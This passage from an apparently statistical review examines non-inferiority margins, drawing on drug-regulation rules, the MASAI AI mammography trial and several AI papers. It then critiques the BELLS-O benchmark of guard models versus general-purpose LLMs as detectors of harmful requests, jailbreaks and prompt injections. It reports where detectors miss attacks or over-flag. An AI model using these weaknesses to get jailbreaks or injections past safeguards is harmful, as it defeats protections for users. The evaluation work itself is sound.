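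The way the plan divides the data is a weak point. Tempest-Walters would use 80% of the exchanges to refine the summary format and keep 20% for a single final test, and says the power of that test needs separate confirmation. If a field had 500 exchanges, the final test would have 100. By the reasoning above, a sample with 80% power at the 5% level has about 30% power when cut to a fifth of its size. Keeping 500 exchanges for the final test would mean collecting about 2,500 in each field, or more if the same few professionals supplied many of them.

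## How a margin is set: drug trials and an AI breast-screening trial

Suppose a candidate's true detection rate for harmful messages is 1 percentage point lower than that of the airline's current detector. In a test with 4,700 harmful messages, where the two detectors disagree on 6% of them, the candidate has about an 80% chance of passing as non-inferior with a 2-point margin, but only a 2.5% chance with a 1-point margin. The choice of margin can therefore matter as much as the data. Drug regulators have long experience with this choice, and their method follows from the reason they needed non-inferiority trials.

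### Why drug trials need a margin

A company normally shows that a drug works by comparing it with a placebo. If a disease kills or disables people and an effective treatment already exists, doctors cannot ethically give some patients a placebo instead. The company has to compare its drug with the existing treatment, called the active control. Many useful drugs are no better than the control, so the company usually tries to show instead that its drug's effect is close enough to the control's that it would also have beaten a placebo.

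In *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines two margins. M1 is the whole effect of the active control compared with placebo. A new drug that falls short of the control by less than M1 still has some effect. M2 is the largest loss of effect that doctors would accept, and it cannot exceed M1. The FDA's example is reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack.

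1. Statisticians pooled the placebo-controlled trials of streptokinase, the older drug that served as the control. Streptokinase lowered the death rate by an estimated 2.6 percentage points, and the lower end of the 95% interval was 2.1.
2. The lower end, 2.1 points, became M1, in case the true effect was smaller than the estimate.
3. The FDA made a clinical decision that a new drug should keep at least half of this benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points.
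4. The trial had to rule out a death rate on reteplase more than 1.05 points above the rate on streptokinase. It did so, using a one-sided 95% interval, and the FDA approved the drug.

A loss of 1.05 percentage points means about one extra death for every 95 patients. Expressing the margin in deaths lets doctors argue about whether it is too large.

The decision to keep half is the least secure step. The FDA says that half is typical at least partly because trials become impractically large if a drug has to keep 60% or more. By the sample-size formula in the previous section, keeping 60% takes about 1.6 times as many patients as keeping half, and keeping 75% takes four times as many. EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, objected to M2 when it commented on the FDA's 2010 draft. It called the fraction subjective and argued that ruling out M1 should be enough,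 because a placebo-controlled trial only has to show an effect above zero. The FDA kept M2 in the final version, reasoning that if it is unethical to give patients a placebo instead of an effective treatment, it is also unethical to give them a drug that lacks most of that treatment's benefit.

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft open for comment until May 2026, is stricter about fractions. The agency accepts a kept fraction as a safeguard when a company only needs to show that its drug beats a placebo. It does not accept a kept fraction as a reason to call a loss tolerable, since a large loss is not acceptable just because the control has a large effect.

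The airline's current detector flags 85% of harmful messages and 4% of harmless ones. A detector that flagged 4% of all messages at random would catch 4% of the harmful ones, so the current detector's effect, compared with random flagging, is 81 percentage points. A replacement that kept half of that effect could miss 40 more of every 100 harmful messages.

The reasoning behind M1 is more useful for detectors than the fraction. A drug trial without a placebo group cannot measure M1, so the company has to assume that the control works as well as it did in earlier trials. The FDA calls this the constancy assumption. The assumption failed for streptokinase when death rates on placebo fell over the years, because the same percentage reduction then saved fewer lives. For later clot-dissolving drugs, the FDA therefore set the margin as a ratio of death rates. The tenecteplase trial had to rule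 out a death rate 1.14 times that of the control, and the upper limit on the ratio was 1.104.

People who test detectors do not need the constancy assumption, because they can run the equivalent of a placebo, such as a simple keyword filter, on the same messages. The filter is very easy to include and harms nobody. If it catches 84% of the harmful messages and the current detector catches 85%, the test set is too easy to show much about a new detector that scores close to the current one. The European Medicines Agency considers a trial with all three groups (new drug, existing drug and placebo) the best design scientifically, but says that ethics often prevent it.

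The FDA uses a finding of "non-inferior" to support a conclusion that the new drug works, and warns that a non-inferiority trial will rarely show that two drugs are equivalent or similar. Drug trials are therefore a precedent against writing "matches" on the basis of a non-inferiority result.

### Switching from one test to the other

The same interval can be tested for both non-inferiority and superiority, so an author may be tempted to report whichever test succeeds. The European regulator's 2000 paper, *Points to consider on switching between superiority and non-inferiority*, allows a company that has shown non-inferiority to test the same interval for superiority without correcting for testing twice. If a superiority test fails, the company may normally claim non-inferiority only if it fixed a margin in advance. The FDA takes the same position for trials with one main outcome and one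 dose.

The move to superiority is safe because any interval that shows superiority also shows non-inferiority. With the airline's 2-point margin, an interval that lies above zero also lies above -2. The lower end of a 95% interval is above the true gap in only 2.5% of samples. If the true gap is -2 or lower, both claims would be false, but the chance of making either one is just the chance of wrongly claiming non-inferiority, which is at most 2.5%. If the true gap is above -2 but no higher than zero, only the superiority claim would be false, and the chance of making it is also at most 2.5%.

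Switching from a failed superiority test to a non-inferiority claim is unsafe because every interval supports non-inferiority at some margin. Suppose a vendor hopes to show that its detector is better and gets an interval of [-2.6, +1.6]. The detector fails the superiority test, and it also fails non-inferiority at a margin of 2 points. If the vendor can still choose the margin, it can pick 3 points and write "no worse than the leading detector". Readers couldn't tell from that sentence that the margin was chosen after the result.

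Careless work is also more dangerous in a non-inferiority test. The FDA points out that it tends to make two treatments look alike, which can make a superiority trial fail but help a non-inferiority trial succeed. Mislabelled test messages likewise make two detectors look more alike. If 10% of the messages labelled harmful are really harmless, and both detectors flag those equally often, a true gap of -2.1 points shrinks to about -1.9 and moves inside the margin. An author who planned only a superiority test had less reason to guard against such errors.

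The European Medicines Agency's draft would replace the 2000 rule with a tighter one. The agency would rarely accept a switch from superiority to non-inferiority once a trial has started. Among other reasons, the company may be trying to rescue a failed trial, it may pick a margin to fit the data, and the comparator may be unsuitable for a non-inferiority test. Companies that want to test for superiority after non-inferiority would also have to specify that test in advance and include it in their plan for multiple tests, even though both tests use the same interval. The argument from nested claims covers only one outcome, and the agency warns that extra tests can produce too many false claims when a trial has secondary outcomes. Detector papers often report many outcomes. A paper with five test sets and two measures has ten chances to find superiority. If the tests were independent and the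 detectors equally good, at least one test would show superiority by chance about 22% of the time.

### The MASAI trial of AI-supported mammography

Sweden normally has two radiologists read each screening mammogram, which takes a lot of skilled time. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the MASAI trial, which tested whether AI could safely replace part of that work. The AI sorted examinations for reading by one radiologist or two and helped with detection. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the group with standard double reading. The AI would be useful even if it only matched standard double reading, because it would save reading time.

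The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. This rate is the closest measure a screening programme has of harmful misses, although some interval cancers grow only after the mammogram. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) gives the sensitivity, or detection rate, as 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups.

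The published rates and group sizes correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, which is enough to estimate a confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates. The ratio is 0.88, and the standard error of its logarithm is √(1/82 + 1/93), or about 0.15, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.65 to 1.18. Each woman was in only one group, so the comparison is unpaired and the interval is wide for a trial of this size.

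| Measure | AI-supported | Double reading | Approximate 95% interval | Wording it permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | Ratio of 0.65 to 1.18 | "is not worse", with the margin stated |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | Gain of 1 to 13 points | "beats" |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | Within 0.25 points of zero | "matches within 0.25 points", if somebody had set that margin beforehand |

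Gommers and colleagues concluded that the interval-cancer rate was non-inferior, which implies that the margin allowed a rise of roughly 18% or more. An 18% rise would mean about 32 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women screened. Whether that is tolerable depends on the value of the saved reading time. The FDA's method for setting a margin would start from the number of interval cancers that the second radiologist prevents, because that is the benefit that could be lost.

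The switching rule allows the same interval to be tested for superiority. The interval includes 1, so the trial did not show superiority. With so few interval cancers, the rate would have had to fall by about a quarter for the trial to show a reduction. Some news reports claimed a reduction anyway. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* says that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%, and The ASCO Post's headline, *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, makes the same claim without a number. The 12% is the best estimate, but the data are also compatible with an 18% increase.

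The gain in sensitivity justifies the word "beats" (epocrates gives a p-value of 0.031), but it is weaker evidence of fewer missed cancers than it sounds. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening, divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Working backwards gives about 340 cancers found at screening with AI and 260 without. Sensitivity rose mainly because of these 80 extra cancers, since the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other extra cancers would probably have stayed unnoticed until a later screening, or perhaps for good. Finding them early may be very valuable, but the interval-cancer rate is the test of whether screening misses fewer cancers, and on that measure the AI was only non-inferior.

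### Four justifications in AI papers

Drug regulators expect a company to justify its margin. Four AI papers from 2026 also justify theirs, each on different grounds. Not all of them compare safety detectors, but a paper that does could use any of their arguments.

Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, studied image generators that learn by scoring their own pictures. Training on these scores alone made the pictures worse, so the comparator method sent every picture to an outside judge, and the candidate methods sent only a fraction. The margin was half of the judge's known effect, which is the difference in score between the comparator and training with no outside judge. On GenEval, which tests whether pictures match their prompts, a generator called Scale-RAE scored 56.0 with the judge and 44.9 without it, so the margin was 5.55 points.

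This resembles the FDA's M2, but Chen and Pan halved the estimated effect instead of its lower limit, and took the estimate from the same study that used the margin. A bigger problem is that their placebo, training without a judge, was harmful, and counting that harm as part of the judge's benefit widens the margin. As a result, a training method could pass on DPG-Bench, a second test of the same ability, and leave the generator worse than before training. The margin put the DPG-Bench pass mark for the generator Scale-RAE at 76.75, below its score of 76.9 before any of this training. For another generator, Show-o2, the pass mark was 84.0 and the starting score was 85.0.

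Measuring the judge's benefit from the untrained generator instead would shrink the margins from 5.55 and 2.25 points to 3.25 and 1.05 on Scale-RAE, and from 3.70 and 1.90 to 1.90 and 0.45 on Show-o2. Chen and Pan's full method would still pass everywhere with about one picture in 32 going to the judge. With one in 64, it passes under their margins but would fail under the smaller ones on both generators. Their main claims still hold, since the method beats the comparator with one picture in 16. But the half rule is only as good as the baseline, which for a safety detector should be something the user might really do instead.

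Brom bases the 2-point margin mentioned earlier on the number of test items. With 2,000 items, an accuracy near 95% has a confidence interval of about 1 point on each side, and Brom concludes that 2 points is the smallest margin a paired comparison can show. By the sample-size formula, this is right only if the two models disagree as often as possible. Two models that are each wrong on 5% of items can disagree on at most 10%, and at that rate the smallest margin with 80% power is 1.98 points. If they disagree on 6%, it is about 1.5 points.

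A more basic objection is that the margin depends on the evaluator's budget. With 200 items instead of 2,000, the same worst-case reasoning gives a margin of about 6 points, but a smaller test does not make it acceptable for a detector to let through 6 more harmful messages in every hundred. Even a loss of 2 points means 40% more errors for a detector that is 95% accurate. A test's resolution determines whether it can answer the question, not how much loss is tolerable. The European Medicines Agency rejects what it calls an "arbitrary achievable margin" for this reason, and tells companies to acknowledge when a feasible trial cannot meet the standard. Brom is open about the limitation, and the paper's scripts let readers enter their own margin.

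Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, compared ten models that use survey answers to identify people who have had a heart attack. To test whether a transparent model was non-inferior to the others, they fixed a margin of 0.005 in AUROC before computing the results. They justify the margin as smaller than any difference likely to matter, close to the variation between training runs, and about a tenth of the study's main effect. That effect was the drop of about 0.05 in AUROC when they removed two survey items that give away the diagnosis, such as whether the person has had a chest scan.

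The size of that drop has no bearing on how much loss of accuracy is acceptable in a screening programme. If the drop had been 0.2, the same reasoning would have allowed a margin of 0.02. The margin was also wider than the range of scores across all ten models, which was 0.0045 without the two items (0.8395 to 0.8440). Even the worst model's point estimate was within the margin of the best, so the transparent model was very likely to pass. The result is still informative because it shows, on a very large sample, that the models hardly differ.

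The claim that 0.005 is too small to matter would be a proper justification if evidence supported it, but the study's own figures cast some doubt on it. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues applied their models to 430,755 people surveyed a year later, a version of logistic regression had an AUROC 0.0036 below the best model's. At the screening thresholds, its specificity was 1.4 points lower and its sensitivity 0.5 points higher. That means about 5,700 more false alarms and about 120 more heart attacks found. Some of the difference comes from where the thresholds fell, but a health service would probably notice it.

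Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues (2026), in *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics*, tested a commercial detector of AI-generated speech from Resemble AI, where three of the four authors work. They compared groups of recordings, not two detectors, to show that the detector's accuracy does not depend on what people say or who is speaking. They call their 2-point margin strict because three large drug trials used margins of 3.5, 8 and 12 points.

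Those trials measured blood clots or death, children's need for further antibiotics, and control of HIV. A one-point loss means something different on each of these measures, and none is comparable to a one-point loss in a speech detector's accuracy. The detector was right 98.3% of the time, so a 2-point margin is larger than its whole error rate of 1.7%. It could be wrong twice as often for one group of speakers as for another, and the two groups would still count as equivalent.

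The data contain milder cases of this. The detector was wrong on 1.3% of recordings from speakers in the eastern United States and 2.3% of those from speakers in the west. The 99% interval for this gap was 0.3 to 1.7 points, and for the gap between women and men it was 0.1 to 1.4. Both intervals exclude zero and fit inside the margin, so the correct wording is "slightly worse, by less than 2 points". Müller and colleagues call the differences negligible and the detector indifferent to gender and region. Their formula treats recordings as independent, although speakers supplied more than one each, so these two intervals are probably too narrow. For benign and malicious speech, the intervals include zero and fit inside the margin, so "matches within 2 points" is fair.

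They also infer that the margin is demanding because random halves of some subsets, with 1,280 recordings each, failed the test. But the halves did not really differ, so the failures only show that 1,280 recordings are too few for a 2-point margin.

### When a worse detector passes

A generous margin lets a worse detector pass a non-inferiority test, and a larger sample makes this more likely. The candidate that is 1 point worse had an 80% chance of passing with 4,700 harmful messages and would almost always pass with 20,000. A larger sample reduces error in the estimated gap, but it does not correct for a margin that is too wide.

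A better remedy than demanding superiority is to calculate the margin from the harm that a loss would cause. Demanding superiority would exclude every detector that is equally good and cheaper, and the airline would go on paying for the expensive one. Suppose the airline receives 1,000 harmful messages a month, so that each percentage point of detection rate represents 10 messages. If a missed message costs it $200 on average and the candidate is $3,000 a month cheaper, the saving covers the cost of 15 extra misses. The airline breaks even at a loss of 1.5 points, so the margin should be no wider than that. With 6% of messages discordant, the test then needs about 2,100 harmful messages. If the airline can label only 500, it should report that it could not settle the question rather than widen the margin.

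Regulators disagree about whether a benefit such as a lower price can justify a wider margin. The FDA allows a wider margin for a drug with fewer side effects or some other important advantage. The European Medicines Agency's draft does not let companies count assumed advantages when they set the margin, and would have them demonstrate those advantages separately. For detectors, it seems reasonable to separate price, which the buyer knows before the test, from a promised benefit such as fewer false alarms, which needs its own interval.

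If a single missed message could help somebody kill people, no saving would justify a miss, and the tolerable loss is close to zero. Testing a margin of 0.1 points would take about 470,000 harmful messages. No airline could collect that many, so it can realistically only require superiority or run the new detector alongside the old one. A sensible margin limits the loss from only one replacement, so small losses can add up if the airline changes detectors several times. A published interval lets a buyer who can tolerate a loss of only half a point apply that margin instead of the vendor's.

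## Guard models said to match general-purpose language models: BELLS-O

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 detectors in *BELLS-O*. For the leading ones, they publish both the paired intervals and the discordant counts, so buyers can apply their own margin. Their figures can help the many companies that must choose between a small guard model and a large general-purpose model. A chat assistant has to wait for its detector, so if the guard model caught as many harmful requests in a fraction of the time, it would be the obvious choice.

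In an abstract for a workshop at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, Waibl and colleagues wrote that the top guard models "match frontier LLMs on detection", at about 95% against 94%. They had run each detector once. For a later version they added repeated runs and paired tests, and they now write that "detection does not separate the leading systems". The new wording is close to "could not be told apart", a weaker claim than "match".

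### How the benchmark forms a top group

The input test has 300 harmless requests and 1,100 harmful ones, 100 for each of 11 categories such as privacy, self-harm and cyber attacks. Waibl and colleagues wrote 300 of the harmful requests, took 420 from existing datasets and had a language model generate the other 380. The output test has 300 harmless and 1,000 harmful exchanges, and the detector judges the reply in each. Separate datasets cover jailbreaks. The general-purpose models received a short instruction to answer 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless.

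On input and output, nearly every detector went through the whole test five times, at temperature 0 (a setting that makes a model's answers almost repeatable) where the provider allowed it. The standard deviation of accuracy between runs was at most 0.74 percentage points. These repeats show that a detector gives the same verdict on the same request, but not how it would do on other requests, so five runs over 1,100 requests are less informative than one run over 5,500 different requests. Waibl and colleagues correctly base their intervals on the number of requests. They run the paired tests on the first repetition, and the conclusions are the same on the other four.

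For each test, they take the five detectors with the highest detection rates and compare all ten pairs with McNemar's test. The "top group" is the leader plus any of the other four whose detection rate does not differ significantly from the leader's. On the input test, the leader is Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a guard model from Alibaba's Qwen team, with a detection rate of 94.9%. Two general-purpose models are also in the top group: gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable model from OpenAI, and ministral-3b, a small model from the French company Mistral. The other two detectors, IBM's Granite Guardian and PolyGuard-Qwen, are guard models and fall outside the top group.

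If the five detectors were equally good and the ten tests were independent, at least one test would show a difference at the usual 5% threshold about 40% of the time. Waibl and colleagues therefore use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Two detectors count as different only if the p-value for their comparison is below 0.5%. This keeps the chance of any false difference among the ten tests at or below 5%, even if the tests are not independent.

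### What the correction does to "matches"

The table compares each of the other four detectors with Qwen3Guard on the 1,100 harmful requests. The last interval in each row extends 2.81 standard errors to either side of the gap, instead of 1.96, to apply the Bonferroni correction for ten comparisons.

| Detector | Only Qwen3Guard flags | Only this detector flags | Gap in points, 95% interval | Interval widened for ten comparisons | In the top group? |
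|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 40 | 23 | -1.55 [-2.96, -0.13] | [-3.57, +0.48] | Yes |
| Granite Guardian | 29 | 9 | -1.82 [-2.91, -0.73] | [-3.38, -0.25] | No |
| ministral-3b | 46 | 25 | -1.91 [-3.41, -0.41] | [-4.05, +0.24] | Yes |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 34 | 12 | -2.00 [-3.20, -0.80] | [-3.72, -0.28] | No |

If this were the only comparison, the guard model Qwen3Guard's 1.55-point lead over gpt-oss-120b would be statistically significant, since the interval of [+0.13, +2.96] lies above zero and the p-value is 4.4%. Waibl and colleagues call the difference not significant only because they made ten comparisons. That is a good reason not to write that Qwen3Guard beats gpt-oss-120b, but it doesn't support the claim that gpt-oss-120b is as good.

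A claim of non-inferiority needs a margin, and Waibl and colleagues do not name one. With a margin of 3 points, gpt-oss-120b is narrowly non-inferior on the ordinary interval, whose limit is 2.96 points, though it is also worse than the leader. It fails the non-inferiority test with a margin of 2 points. On the widened interval it fails at 3 points too, and the result is unresolved. Choosing 3 points after seeing the 2.96 would also be the kind of late choice that drug regulators guard against. ministral-3b fails the test at 3 points on either interval.

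The right interval depends on how many claims the evaluator means to make. The ordinary interval is right for a single pair chosen beforehand. An evaluator who looks through ten pairs and reports the ones that match has ten chances to be wrong, just like one looking for wins, and needs the wider, corrected interval. Used this way, the correction makes it harder to claim either that one detector "beats" another or that it "matches" it. But if "not significant" is enough for "matches", the correction makes a match easier to claim, because a wider interval is more likely to include zero.

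With no correction, Qwen3Guard is alone in the top group and the other four detectors are significantly behind. With the correction for ten pairs, the group has three members. A strict reader might want to correct for all 276 possible pairs among the 24 detectors in the input test, which would lower the threshold to about 0.02% and put all five detectors in the group. Demanding stronger evidence therefore makes more detectors seem equally good, even though the data are the same.

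Adjusting for related attacks also makes it harder to find a significant difference. One of the jailbreak datasets contains 8,233 attacks built from only ten harmful requests. Waibl and colleagues estimate that this multiplies the variance by about 53, so the attacks carry roughly as much information as 155 independent ones. When they allowed for such clusters, two of the ten jailbreak comparisons went from "differ" to "not significant". They were right to make the adjustment, which shows that the evidence about those pairs is weaker than it would otherwise have seemed, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the detectors are closer.

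The rule can also favour the detector whose gap was measured less precisely. It excludes Granite Guardian and includes ministral-3b, although Granite Guardian is slightly closer to the leader and the data limit its possible shortfall to 2.9 points, against 3.4 for ministral-3b. Granite Guardian's shortfall is clear because it disagrees with the leader on only 38 requests, while ministral-3b disagrees on 71. An airline worried about the largest loss it might suffer would prefer Granite Guardian.

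The top group can be read as a list of detectors that might be the best of the five. A stricter standard should then produce a longer list, because ruling a detector out takes more evidence, and ministral-3b belongs on the list because its gap is uncertain. But this does not show that every detector on the list is as good as the best. Waibl and colleagues warn in their discussion of limitations that "a difference that is not significant does not show that two systems are equivalent". They add that the order within a top group means nothing and that detectors outside the first five might belong to it too. However, the top group is marked in the ranking tables, which more people will see than the discussion of limitations.

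Grouping the detectors that are nearly as good as the leader would need a different rule, such as including each detector whose widened interval lies entirely above minus the margin. With a margin of 3.5 points, that rule would include only Granite Guardian, and with a margin of 2 points it would include no detector. The input test is not far too small for this purpose. If two detectors were equally good and disagreed as often as Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b do, 1,100 harmful requests would give about an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority within 2 points in a single planned comparison. With an allowance for ten comparisons, the same chance would require about 1,900 requests.

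### The pairs that support the claim, and the case for speed

The workshop claim was about guard models, so the guard model is the candidate and the general-purpose model is the comparator. Qwen3Guard did better on input than "matches" implies. Even on the widened interval, it is at most 0.48 points worse than gpt-oss-120b, and it may be 3.6 points better.

On input, the guard models that match a general-purpose model are the two outside the top group. The gap between Granite Guardian and gpt-oss-120b is -0.27 points, with an interval of [-1.71, +1.16], and for PolyGuard-Qwen it is -0.45 [-1.78, +0.87]. Both intervals fit inside a 2-point margin, as do those for the gaps between these two guard models and ministral-3b. On output, Qwen3Guard matches OpenAI's GPT-5.2 within 2 points (+0.30 [-0.99, +1.59]), and neither flagged any of the 300 harmless replies. When the intervals are widened to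 account for ten comparisons, these matches need a margin of about 2.5 points. The workshop abstract was therefore right about several pairs, at a margin that nobody had stated, although the comparison of 95% with 94% could not have shown this.

Waibl and colleagues conclude that the practical reason to choose a guard model for ordinary moderation is its speed. Qwen3Guard took 0.19 seconds per request to check inputs, compared with 0.72 for gpt-oss-120b and 1.04 for GPT-5.2. It took 0.13 seconds to check outputs, compared with 1.12 for GPT-5.2. Some of the difference is due to the set-up, because Qwen3Guard ran on a local machine and the times for the other two include network delay. But among detectors run over the network, most of the specialized ones answered in 0.21 to 0.34 seconds, while the median for general-purpose models was over 0.9.

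Price is a less reliable argument for the guard model because it depends on how many requests the processor handles at once. Running Qwen3Guard once over the input test cost $0.18 on a rented processor that handled one request at a time, twice as much as gpt-oss-120b and more than four times as much as ministral-3b. When the processor handled up to 512 requests together, the cost fell to $0.006. The guard model would therefore save a lot of money for a busy service but might save none for a service with few requests.

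A detector chosen for its speed only has to be not much worse than the slower one, and the intervals support that for Qwen3Guard. The same argument would mislead a company that wanted to replace Qwen3Guard with ministral-3b, perhaps because ministral-3b is cheap and doesn't need its own processor. Both are in the top group, but the company could lose 3.4 points of detection, or 4.1 on the widened interval.

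The settings matter as much as the gaps that the tests compare. Before the main runs, Waibl and colleagues tried three instructions on four general-purpose models. The shortest worked best for GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, but a longer one raised the accuracy of Mistral Large 3 from 94.5% to 96.4% and that of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 74.5% to 84.5%. They then gave every model the shortest one, to stay neutral. They also did not run GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model in the benchmark, on ordinary moderation. The claim that guard models "match frontier LLMs" therefore refers to a particular set of models given one short instruction, and a company that tuned the instruction might well get a different result.

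### What detection rates leave out

The top groups depend on detection rate alone, so a detector can enter one by flagging too much. On output, ministral-3b has the highest detection rate, 96.1%, and a false positive rate of 6.9%. Qwen3Guard detects 95.8% and flagged none of the harmless replies. Their detection rates differ by 0.3 points [-1.15, +1.75], so they match within 2 points. Among the harmless replies, the two disagree only on the 21 or so that ministral-3b flagged, so Qwen3Guard's false positive rate is about 7 points lower, with an interval of roughly 4 to 10.

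Suppose the airline's assistant writes 100,000 replies and 1% of them are harmful. At these rates, ministral-3b would catch 961 harmful replies and block about 6,800 harmless ones, so about 12% of its flags would be correct. Qwen3Guard would catch 958 harmful replies and could block anywhere from zero to about 1,300 harmless ones, because zero false alarms out of 300 is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%.

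Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, is a more extreme case. On the jailbreak datasets it detects 95.3% of harmful prompts, compared with 90.5% for GPT-5.2, and the gap of 4.7 points [+3.4, +6.1] is still clearly significant after the correction. Under the rule for top groups, it is the only detector in the top group on jailbreaks. But it also flags 81.9% of the harmless prompts in those datasets, while GPT-5.2 flags about 16%.

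In fairness to Lakera, those harmless prompts are unusual. Many of them wrap an innocent question in the kind of text that people use for jailbreaks, and a vendor could argue that such a wrapper should be flagged whatever is inside it. In one dataset all the harmless prompts wrap the same sentence, so the rate there is weak evidence about other requests. This defence does not apply to the input test, where the harmless requests are plain. Lakera Guard flagged 20.3% of them, and no other detector flagged more than 2.3%.

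The test can also miss false alarms that come with a high detection rate. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe, which Waibl and colleagues count as harmful. If they had counted it as safe, its detection rate on input would have been 82.3% instead of 94.9%, and it would not have been in the top five. The false positive rate under the stricter setting is zero, but the benchmark leaves out borderline requests, where a detector that flags anything controversial is most likely to raise false alarms. Waibl and colleagues expect such requests to raise false positives for both guard models and general-purpose models, but did not measure this. An airline that gets many awkward but innocent questions about blades and batteries should test the stricter setting on its own messages.

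### A bias from the model that wrote the test

In the first run of the benchmark, ministral-3b detected about 97% of the harmful requests and ranked first by a wide margin. Waibl and colleagues doubted this result because the model had done less well on other benchmarks and because an uncensored version of a Mistral model had generated the synthetic requests. They suspected that text from a language model carries statistical traces of that model, and that a related model can detect them.

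To remove the traces, they trained a model from a different family to rewrite machine-made requests in a more human style. "How do I access someone's browser history without their knowledge?" became "Ways of getting into someones browsing data secretly." After the rewriting, ministral-3b's detection rate fell by 3 points, to about 94%, and the other detectors' rates changed little. They rewrote only 380 of the 1,100 harmful requests. The overall fall amounts to about 33 requests, so the detection rate on the rewritten ones must have dropped by nearly 9 points.

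Such a bias is larger than the statistical uncertainty in these comparisons. At 97%, ministral-3b would have been about 2 points ahead of Qwen3Guard instead of 2 points behind, and the interval for the difference between them extends only 1.5 points either way. Like wrong labels, this bias shifts the whole interval, so the interval's width does not account for it. Another thousand requests from the same Mistral model would have given ministral-3b the same advantage.

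Some of the advantage may remain. Waibl and colleagues compared each detector's results on the synthetic requests with its results on the rest. Most did slightly better on the synthetic ones, by a median of 2.8 points. The difference was 4.9 points for ministral-3b, 4.8 for Mistral Large 3 and -0.3 for Qwen3Guard. They see no sign of a special advantage for the Mistral family, because each difference is uncertain by 3 to 6 points. This result is also unresolved, and they acknowledge that their checks cannot show whether the rewriting removed the traces or only weakened them.

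Excluding the requests that came from the generator affects the top group. On the remaining 720, Qwen3Guard detects 95.0% and ministral-3b 91.2%, a lead of 3.8 points, which is twice the lead on the full set. Even if the two disagreed on 10% of those requests, the lead would be significant after the correction for ten comparisons, and ministral-3b would drop out of the top group. Qwen3Guard's lead over gpt-oss-120b shrinks to 0.8 points. The output test doesn't allow the same check, because a Mistral model generated all the replies before another model rewrote them. Ministral-3b's first place on that test is probably the least secure result in the benchmark.

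The model that selects the test items can also bias the results. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose which synthetic requests went on to the human check, and as a detector it flags 77.4% of the synthetic requests but 57.8% of the others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the next largest difference, at 12.2 points. Waibl and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the filter favoured requests that Claude models detect easily.

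### The earlier finding that general-purpose models win

A year earlier, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) had reached almost the opposite conclusion in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*. They built on *BELLS*, a 2024 framework for testing safeguards, to compare five detectors on the market with six general-purpose models. Their ranking used a score that gives a quarter of the weight to detecting plain harmful requests, a quarter to detecting jailbreaks, and half to avoiding false positives. GPT-4 came first with 0.926, and the best market detector, NVIDIA's NeMo, scored 0.820. They concluded that general models "consistently outperform" specialized ones. A forum post about the work, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, describes the market detectors as "significantly worse", although the paper contains no significance test.

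The claim is well supported at the top of the table but weakly supported in the middle. The ranges around GPT-4's score (±0.020) and NeMo's (±0.075) do not overlap. The weakest general-purpose model, Mistral Large, scored 0.825 ± 0.037, only 0.005 above NeMo, and the paper does not show that it is better. The ± figures are also hard to interpret. NeMo's false positive rate is given as ±14.4 points, but ordinary sampling error on 330 harmless requests would be about 4 points. GPT-4 also supplied the test's first round of labels, which humans then reviewed, and Mariaccia and colleagues admit that this labelling may have helped it slightly.

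The two benchmarks conflict less than their headline results suggest, mainly because they tested different products. The five market detectors in the 2025 benchmark included LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, which their developers built to detect jailbreaks. LLM Guard flagged none of the plain harmful requests in nine of the 11 categories. NeMo, the best of the five, was itself a general-purpose model, GPT-3.5, with an elaborate prompt. The earlier comparison did not include Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian or PolyGuard, the guard models that do well in *BELLS-O*.

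Part of the older conclusion also holds. On three of the four jailbreak datasets in *BELLS-O*, general-purpose models have a higher median detection rate than the specialized detectors and flag fewer harmless prompts. The result is reversed on the two datasets of prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text for a model to obey. PIGuard, a small specialized detector, catches 92.1% of the injections with 0.3% false positives, while gpt-oss-120b catches 69.2% with 2.6%. The gap in detection is 22.9 points [+19.2, +26.5], which is enough to say that PIGuard "beats" gpt-oss-120b on those datasets. But the general-purpose models were told to look for harm, and many of the injections ask for nothing very harmful, so mentioning injections in their instructions might close much of the gap.

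Neither benchmark supports a claim about guard models as a class. On the input test of *BELLS-O*, detection rates range from 18.3% (Google's ShieldGemma-2B) to 94.9% (Qwen3Guard) for the specialized detectors, and from 61.9% to 93.5% for the general-purpose models. "Guard models match general-purpose models" is true for a few pairs of detectors and badly wrong for others, so a comparison has to name the two detectors.

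## Rankings the data do not settle: computer-use guards and jailbreak monitors

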